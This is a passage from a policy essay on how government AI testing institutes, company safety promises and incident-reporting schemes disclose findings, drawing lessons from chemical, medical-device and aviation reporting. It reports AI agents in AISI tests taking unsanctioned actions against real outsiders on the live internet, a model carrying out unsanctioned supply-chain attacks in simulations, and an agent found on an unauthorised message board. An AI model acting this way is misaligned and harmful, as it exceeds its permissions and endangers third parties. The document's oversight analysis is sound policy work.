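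The office has also opened a complaint tool and the kind of whistleblower channel that the Code's drafters wanted, so outsiders can send it information. It is harder for them to get information from the Commission, even when that information would be of little use to an attacker. At a press briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesperson warned that the EU could recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

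## Government testing institutes and what they publish

The EU's AI Office relies mainly on what developers report about their own models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) often test models before public release, with the companies' consent. By late October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Bodies like these are the natural recipients of the confidential reports that safety advocates accept. During 2026 the two had similar access to models, but AISI kept publishing its findings and CAISI mostly stopped.

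### How the institutes get access

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day. The table draws on NIST's account, the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's list of its publications and press reports.

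| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Developers taking part | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
| What testers see | Models before release, sometimes with misuse filters off; some companies' internal monitoring systems | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
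| Who receives results | The developer, national security partners, foreign counterparts and, for many findings, the public | The developer and officials from several agencies, who meet in a group called the TRAINS Taskforce |
| Who controls publication | AISI, as far as outsiders can tell | White House officials, since June 2026 |

NIST didn't say whether a company could delay, edit or veto a result before publication, or whether CAISI had any duty to publish results. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that within a week the Commerce Department had taken details of the agreements off its website without explanation. The companies' names were already in the press, so it is unclear what the removal protected.

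AISI was more guarded at first than it is now. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colour names such as red and purple, attributing them only to "major labs", according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Anonymous results can show a trend, but they don't tell buyers which models to avoid. By that December, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly published pre-release evaluations of two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

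### Published evaluations and system cards

Developers describe their own tests of a model in a document called a system card. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and revised its section on alignment six days later. In the change log, the company clarified which tests it had built after training the model and warned that seeing no failures in those tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

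On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target depends on, more often than previous OpenAI models had. Outsiders would have to take parts of OpenAI's account on trust, such as which tests the model can't have trained on. AISI had no product to sell, and its comparison was unfavorable to the newer model. But its report appeared 25 days after OpenAI's card, and a simulation can't show how often the model would carry out such attacks in ordinary use.

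The hacking evaluations from the spring have a different weakness. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete one of its simulated attacks on a company from start to finish. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds the important limit that nobody was defending the simulated network. AISI wrote that after it published its pre-release evaluation of Mythos Preview, it received a newer version, which did better and became the first model to finish both of its simulated networks. Anyone who read only the pre-release evaluation would have underestimated the newer version. Developers may not mind results like these being published, either, since a high hacking score that warns some readers can also advertise the model to others.

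Some of what the institutes find reaches the public only through the developer. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it may have found more. CAISI may also have privately reported findings that the companies left out. Readers of the cards can't tell which happened, and the developer decides how to word the findings that do appear.

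### The August incident

In early August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. An agent did something unsanctioned in 10 of the test's 122 runs, which used several models. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had its misuse filters disabled. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

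AISI was partly at fault. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that it had allowed internet access and turned off developers' filters to measure the models' full ability, so the figures don't carry over directly to customers' use. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), one developer said it looked forward to working with AISI to learn more while it did its own investigation. AISI published the unflattering GPT-6 Astra result eight weeks later, and in October it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

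This is good but not conclusive evidence that an institute can depend on companies' goodwill and still publish things they dislike. The agents had targeted outsiders who might have spoken up anyway, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed similar incidents in July, so AISI would have found silence hard to defend. An institute faces much less pressure to publish when a safeguard fails in a test that no outsider knows about, and outsiders can't tell how many such results AISI has withheld.

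### CAISI stops publishing

In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the 2 June executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. CAISI would keep testing models for the government. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a reason to redact parts of a report, but hardly a reason to withhold all of it. The largest developers don't seem to have wanted a weaker institute, since OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

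The pause had exceptions. In July CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. In October the data company Scale AI published a benchmark for chemistry risks made in partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November CAISI asked for public comments on draft guidance about measuring how much help AI gives people, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

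None of these is a CAISI assessment of an American company's model, of the kind it published with AISI in 2024. If CAISI publishes weaknesses only in foreign models, buyers get a lopsided picture even when every finding is accurate. Kimi K3 could be tested without its developer's consent because anyone can download the model, so the developer could not withdraw access.

Lawmakers from both parties complained. In a letter his office released in June, Republican Senator Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", partly because its reports on flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid them. This is the usual argument for public disclosure, made on national security grounds. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary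 to justify the ban on reports, the missing web page and the removal of two directors. He also cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations "as appropriate".

In July, Whitford's *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (2026) reported that technology companies had worries similar to those of policy groups. Whitford expected the problem to persist because civilian and intelligence agencies seemed poorly coordinated. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, was more concerned with motive than coordination. Its *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's gutting of agencies and susceptibility to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI.

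### What companies promise to tell governments

Developers can report dangerous capabilities without waiting for an institute to find them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have promised in writing to do so. The wording below dates from July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and listed such a promise for only those two.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
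| Trigger | A model needs stronger protections than ASL-2, a level on Anthropic's own safety scale | A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" and poses an unmitigated material risk |
| Promise | "We will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" | "aims to share information with appropriate government authorities" |

The difference in triggers may matter more than the difference in verbs described earlier. Anthropic's promise applies once a model needs extra protection, even if the company already has that protection. Google DeepMind's applies only if the risk is unmitigated, so a company confident in its safeguards could reach the capability level and have nothing to report. Officials would then not hear about the capability, though they might want to know before another developer reaches it with weaker safeguards.

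Anthropic's promise has gaps too. The quoted sentence sets no deadline, doesn't say how much detail the government will get, and lets the company choose the "relevant" office. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic's framework the highest score of the twelve it assessed, but only 34 per cent, with a median of 18. It also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification, which is a good reason to check the current text before relying on either promise.

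California may have made these promises firmer. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, though the same researchers say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor could ask whether a company that wrote "will notify" had notified anyone, but it would be very hard to prove that a company had broken a promise only to aim to notify. China's rules go further in one respect by requiring generative AI providers to report illegal content to the authorities, but this duty mostly concerns what users see, not what a model could do.

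These promises probably matter less for models that CAISI or AISI already tests before release than for models that companies use internally and have not offered to either institute.

### The case for testing in private

The advocates first argue that a developer's staff may not know whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, and that people who do know often work for governments and can't discuss it. CAISI's agreements allow evaluators from several agencies to test models in classified environments, and an outside professor could do little of this testing.

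The argument from candour also has some support here. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Few companies would do so if every result were published immediately. Private testing may also improve products. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute* says that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. The companies had their own reasons to fix the problem, so the improvement can't all be credited to AISI. The public knows about it because AISI published the results.

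Some safety advocates want at least part of the results made public. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the president on 11 May to welcome government review of models before release. The group wanted CAISI to have at least an advisory role. It also wanted a public catalogue of methods and findings that would let readers compare developers but leave out trade secrets and dangerous details. It further proposed classified reports to Congress and audits by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress.

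The group also asked reviewers to step aside when their agency is in a legal or contract dispute with the company under review. Such a conflict was already a real possibility, because the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

### Who controls the institutes and their questions

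One objection is that testing depends on consent, so a company that dislikes a result can stop cooperating. Britain had announced no plan for compulsory testing by August 2026. No one has to act on the findings either. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before US export controls took the model offline in June, and that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

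So far, though, the greater threat to publication has come from politicians. The White House removed one CAISI director after four days in April, and the next resigned in July. An Associated Press article carried by ABC News in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring more money to the centre, which has a budget of only $10 million a year. The article contrasts CAISI with the federal road safety agency, which publishes its crash test results.

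AISI is also part of a government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and a former AI chief at GCHQ, the British eavesdropping agency, became its interim director in 2025. These links give AISI influence that CAISI lacks, but would make it easier for ministers to pressure it. There is no sign that ministers have suppressed a report.

Harms advocates also doubt the institutes because the people affected by AI don't choose what gets tested, and more money or independence wouldn't change that. AISI has published work on some everyday harms, including fraud, flattery by chatbots, political misinformation, child sexual abuse material and whether a chatbot will admit to being an AI. But as of late October 2026, no title on its publication list mentioned discrimination in hiring, lending or policing. CAISI has asked for public comments, but on a draft about how to measure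 a risk that officials had already chosen. A jobseeker has nowhere to send a question about whether screening software rejects older people.

### Independent evaluators as go-betweens

An independent evaluator offers a middle course. A company gives it private access under an agreement, and it publishes its conclusions but not everything it saw. METR's work for Anthropic and OpenAI, described earlier, follows this pattern. A president can't silence METR by instructing a government department, but METR can't read classified material and a company can shut it out. When a developer works with both an institute and an evaluator, bad news about it is harder to suppress, because neither the government nor the company controls both reports.

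The value of such a report depends on the terms the two sides agreed on beforehand, including its scope, its timing, who may cut the text, and whether readers can see that something is missing. OpenAI limited the scope of the review of the Hugging Face breach, so even a frank report could not cover the company's worst mistakes. A report that appears months after a model's release can't help anyone decide whether to use the model at launch. If an evaluator publishes these terms with its conclusions, readers can judge how much weight to give the conclusions, and the terms contain nothing an attacker could use.

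The choice of evaluator is the weakest point. Companies' safety claims rest entirely on their own tests or on assessors they pick, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). An assessor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

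Transformer describes a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, that would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. The draft had little chance of passing in that Congress. If a later version passes, CAISI, which the White House told in June to stop publishing, would license the auditors.

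## Chemical plants and medical devices, where the same choice was made earlier

The AI disclosure rules are too new for anyone to know what they will achieve over a decade. Employers have posted hiring audits under New York City's Local Law 144 for a little over three years, and California's SB 53 has been in force for less than one. But American factories have published their toxic emissions since the late 1980s, makers of medical devices have reported malfunctions to the government for decades, and pilots have confidentially reported their own mistakes to NASA since 1976. Researchers and reporters have had time to study the results, and parts of the record are awkward for both groups of advocates.

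### Toxic emissions made public

The Toxics Release Inventory grew out of the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each site. According to *Toxics Release Inventory*, a critical account from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, the requirement applies to firms with ten or more employees that make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical a year, or use 10,000 pounds in some other way. The inventory doesn't limit pollution or fine factories for high releases, so, like the New York law, it depends on people reading the results.

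Investors did respond to the data, at least at first. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) is an event study of the first release, in June 1989. An event study estimates how a company's shares would have moved on a given day if they had followed the market, and treats the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as a reaction to the news. If the market rises 1 per cent and a company that normally tracks it falls by half a per cent, its abnormal return is minus 1.5 per cent. Hamilton found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures, and that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of the release.

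Hamilton didn't track whether companies cut their emissions after their share prices fell. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen did, and found in 1997 that the companies whose shares had fallen furthest went on to make the largest cuts in their reported emissions. The EPA's own totals also fell, by 44 per cent after disclosure began and by 58 per cent between 1988 and 2005. The EPA estimated in 2002 that companies spent an average of $1,100 and just under 20 hours on each report, so the programme looked like good value.

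### Whether the air got cleaner

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* (Brett, 2024) argues that most of this success was an illusion. Later studies attributed much of the decline to "paper changes". Some companies exploited the reporting rules, and others passed their waste to someone else instead of releasing it on site, so the total stayed the same. Early checks suggested that true releases could be up to 2.5 times those reported. One study that Brett quotes concluded that right-to-know programmes had "probably never had any net impact" on manufacturers' environmental performance.

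The inventory also records how many pounds of each chemical are released, but not how poisonous the chemical is. A factory that replaces 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 100 pounds of a potent carcinogen appears to have cut its emissions by 90 per cent.

Brett's verdict may be too sweeping. Brett cites another legal scholar, Katrina Kuh, who reads the evidence as showing that companies do change their conduct. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, used data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions and emitted less. A national trend can't easily explain that pattern, though managers who feared local coverage could have lowered the figures they reported instead of their emissions. Brett also reports early evidence that the inventory reduced health risks most in states that analysed the data and passed it on to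 residents.

Residents also seem to have learned from the inventory. The EPA added several heavily polluting industries to it in 1998 and published their first data in 2000, according to Moulton, Sanders and Wentland. In a separate paper, Sanders found that the new figures led households to revise their beliefs about how polluted their area was. But few people can do much with a table of chemical names, and the EPA took the view that it was "not in the retail information business". For some years the Environmental Defense Fund ran a website called Scorecard, which turned the data into simple comparisons. The fund has since stopped doing this work, as have most of the other groups that did it.

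Some of the most believable successes happened inside companies. Before the law, many had never added up what their plants released, and a few managers acted once they saw the total. A reporting duty might have had the same effect on OpenAI's managers before the Hugging Face breach.

Soon after AI companies made their first voluntary promises to the White House in 2023, the transparency policy scholar Mary Graham warned in *Disclosure Dilemmas* that disclosure can take years or decades to make products safer. The first American rules on company accounts, in 1933 and 1934, didn't standardise the reports and left out banks and railways. The rules improved because investors used the accounts, and because accountants, auditors and rating agencies came to earn a living from them. Local Law 144 has auditors, but almost nobody uses their audits, so nobody with much influence has had a reason to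 demand better ones.

AI regulators could copy the inventory's format by asking every company the same questions every year and collecting the answers in one place. Without such a format, New York's audits are scattered. A common unit like the pound is much harder to copy. A pound of benzene is the same in Ohio and Texas, but a model's hacking score depends on the test, the time allowed and whether the tester switched off the safeguards. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) relays a related worry, that AI disclosure rules can be easy to adopt and still give consumers nothing they can act on. Brett found more promise in disclosure laws that carry legal consequences, which supports EPIC's preference for pairing published audits with a right to sue.

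### Worst-case accidents and the 1999 law

Under the Clean Air Act, chemical plants with large stocks of extremely hazardous chemicals had to send the EPA a risk management plan by 21 June 1999. Each plan included an off-site consequence analysis, which estimated how far a toxic cloud could travel in a worst-case accident and how many people lived within that distance. The FBI and others feared that a national collection of these estimates on the internet would help a terrorist choose a target.

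Within weeks of the deadline, Congress passed a law limiting access to the consequence analyses but not to the rest of each plan. President Clinton signed it on 5 August. EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), a fact sheet for the industry, describes the law. That October, the EPA and FBI explained in a joint notice that officials could no longer disclose the consequence analysis sections to the public.

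Congress still wanted people living near the plants to know about the risks. One supporter told the House that the bill would inform local citizens "while at the same time protecting our national security", according to the Congressional Record. Plants had to hold a public meeting by 5 February 2000, a requirement that FindLaw's *Don't Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans* describes as surprising. In August 2000 the EPA and Department of Justice issued a rule that lets anyone read the restricted sections on paper in federal reading rooms. Readers can take notes but can't make copies. They can see the analyses for up to ten plants anywhere in the country each month, and for any plant whose worst accident could reach where they live or work.

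The public still gets access to the worst-case analyses mainly through the reading rooms. The EPA put the less sensitive parts of the plans into an online search tool in 2024 but took the tool down in April 2025. The 1999 law did not affect the Toxics Release Inventory, so American chemical regulation ended up publishing routine pollution and restricting catastrophic scenarios. On AI, harms advocates tend to start close to the first approach and safety advocates close to the second.

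It is hard to say whether the restriction worked, because neither a terrorist who gave up for lack of a scenario nor a resident who never visited a reading room would leave a trace. A competent chemist could estimate many of the scenarios from the type and quantity of chemical on site, so the law mostly deprived attackers of a ready-made comparison between plants, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard. A public table showing which AI model gives the most help with pathogens would carry the same risk, even if each entry seemed harmless.

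Giving different people different kinds of access to the same document works well for AI too. Illinois's AI law already resembles the reading rooms, since a developer can require its auditor to read sensitive files on the premises without taking notes. Special access for neighbours is harder to copy. A chemical plant endangers the people within a few miles, who are easy to identify and have an obvious claim to know. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers people everywhere, so there is no local group for a regulator to give special access to.

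### Device reports that only the FDA could read

Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove a patient's appendix in Pittsburgh when the surgical stapler locked up. He later searched MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public database of device failures, and found nothing. In a survey of leading surgeons after that, more than two-thirds said they had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

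*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, published by KFF Health News in March 2019, reported that the FDA had let manufacturers file reports on about 100 kinds of device in an internal database instead of MAUDE, its public one. Manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents there since 2016. Deaths still had to appear in MAUDE, so surgeons could see some of the worst outcomes but not most of the malfunctions that might have warned them. Later exemptions let companies combine injuries from lawsuits, and even deaths recorded in medical registries, into single public entries.

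| Device | What the public database showed | What went to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical staplers, 2016 | 84 injuries or malfunctions | Nearly 10,000 malfunctions |
| Pelvic mesh, largest filing | One injury | 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits |
| Da Vinci surgical robots, first summary filing | One report | About 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits |
| MitraClip heart device, largest filings | One report each | As many as 347 deaths, or 1,000 injuries |

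Hardly anyone outside the agency and the companies knew about the programme. Hospital engineers who bought equipment had never heard of it, and neither had the device specialists at ECRI, a non-profit that publishes safety warnings for hospitals. Robert Califf, who ran the FDA from 2016 to 2017, hadn't heard of it either. Someone who noticed a summary entry could request the details under the Freedom of Information Act, but getting them could take up to two years. A sales representative for an exempt product could show a doctor a rival's public reports without mentioning the exempt product's hidden ones.

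This secrecy began around 2000 as a way to save time, and none of it protected the public from an attacker. About 15 reviewers were reading thousands of near-identical reports a month, so the FDA let manufacturers of a few devices with familiar problems send a spreadsheet instead. The FDA published the list of exempt devices at first, and a former official who helped design the scheme couldn't explain why it later stopped doing so. In 2019 the agency refused to give reporters a complete list. It said the programme covered well-understood problems and made its reviews more efficient, and that it had revoked most of the exemptions in 2017.

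After the story appeared, the FDA quickly began a review of stapler safety, announced in May that it would end the programme, and released the old records in June. The records covered 5.7 million incidents, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. In October 2021 the FDA put staplers into a stricter regulatory class and sent doctors new safety advice. Researchers and people suing device makers have since used the released records.

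The agency had held the stapler data for almost two decades. One of its officials, S. Lori Brown, wrote in 2004 that manufacturers had filed more than 5,100 stapler reports in the hidden database's first 28 months. This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases for Data & Society's warning that an agency with the only copy of a report may do nothing with it. But surgeons use staplers in a great many operations, and 10,000 malfunctions mean little unless we know how many times the device worked.

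In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues draw on the FDA's systems to design one for AI. They acknowledge the same limitation, that nobody can calculate risk from a count of incidents without knowing how often people use a model. They would require companies to report a narrow set of severe events, accept voluntary reports of milder ones, and open anonymised data to researchers. All 11 American reporting systems they surveyed give the public some access. Outsiders who see the data can find things the regulator missed. In RADAR, a partnership with universities, researchers detected some serious drug reactions sooner than the FDA did alone.

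MAUDE names the product, but SB 53's yearly anonymised report will not, so a hospital choosing between two AI systems couldn't use it the way Kwazneski tried to use MAUDE. The pelvic mesh filings also show that totals can be unreliable, since a reader can't tell one incident from a thousand unless the law says how to count them. A surgeon knows when a stapler jams, but people harmed by AI often can't tell that it harmed them.

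### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood an instruction in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but it had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

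NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report to NASA anything they did or saw that seemed unsafe. The analysts who read the reports include pilots, with more than 175,000 flying hours between them. They remove the names of people and companies, then publish their findings and a searchable set of the reports.

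People report their own violations because they get something in return. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it learns of the violation some other way. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* calls this a waiver of sanction. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

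The choice of recipient matters just as much. Pilots report to NASA, which, unlike the FAA, can't end their careers. The FAA pays most of the costs, but NASA funds the system's director itself to keep the system independent (NASA, 2016). Pilots were still sceptical in the early years, according to the pilots' association AOPA. They later came to trust the system, which has now received more than two million reports.

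This is the best evidence that confidentiality can produce information that people would have withheld if their reports were made public. It is much less clear how many lives it saved, because aircraft, radar and training all improved over the same decades. Confidentiality covers only part of aviation safety. When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no power to punish anyone, investigates and publishes a detailed account. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) credits much of the industry's improvement to that shared public record, and notes that AI incident databases have no comparable investigators.

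The model has also failed to spread. The railway regulator set up a similar program, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it did little good.

### Whether AI companies would confess

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call the aviation system the gold standard but doubt that it would suit AI. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. A general-purpose model can cause harm in hospitals, banks and schools at once, so no single profession could run the scheme. The labour unions that help administer some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes hardly exist in AI, and a friendly relationship between regulator and industry could lead to regulatory capture.

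Aviation also protects the individuals who report, while most AI proposals ask companies to report. A safe harbour for a company, like the one Zaheed Kara suggests, might shield the executives who made a bad decision. Protecting engineers would do more to encourage early warnings. With that protection, the OpenAI team that saw an agent on an unauthorised message board in May 2026 could have told a neutral body without asking senior managers first.

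Removing identities will be difficult, for the same reason that SB 53's yearly report may not keep companies anonymous. Few companies train frontier models, whereas an account of a near miss in the air could come from almost any pilot. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests replacing free text with fixed categories, each broad enough to contain many reports. This would protect the company but lose the kind of detail that makes pilots' accounts useful to other pilots, as the paper acknowledges.

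Reporting can be mandatory and still protect the people who report. European aviation law requires reports of serious events, accepts voluntary reports of lesser ones, removes identities and does not punish honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes the same combination for the serious incidents that the EU AI Act covers. The rules would still need to define reportable incidents carefully. Research cited by Wei and Heim found that when American states did not require companies to disclose thefts of encrypted data, companies didn't report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

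SB 53 does not cover most of the kinds of incident that pilots report, because three of its four categories require actual harm. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. If AI resembles medicine, a reporting system that requires harm will miss most of the warnings.

Several writers also want an AI equivalent of the crash investigators. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. CSET has recommended an investigative board for serious AI incidents. Such a board could have set its own scope for the Hugging Face review, instead of accepting the 18 days that OpenAI chose.

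Some organization would also have to take NASA's role. CAISI looks like a candidate because it tests models, doesn't regulate anyone, and already deals with the main developers. But the White House's hold over it, described in the previous section, is a serious drawback. An engineer deciding whether to admit a mistake would want to know who else might read the report. Other developers would also learn nothing from the report unless CAISI could publish its findings.
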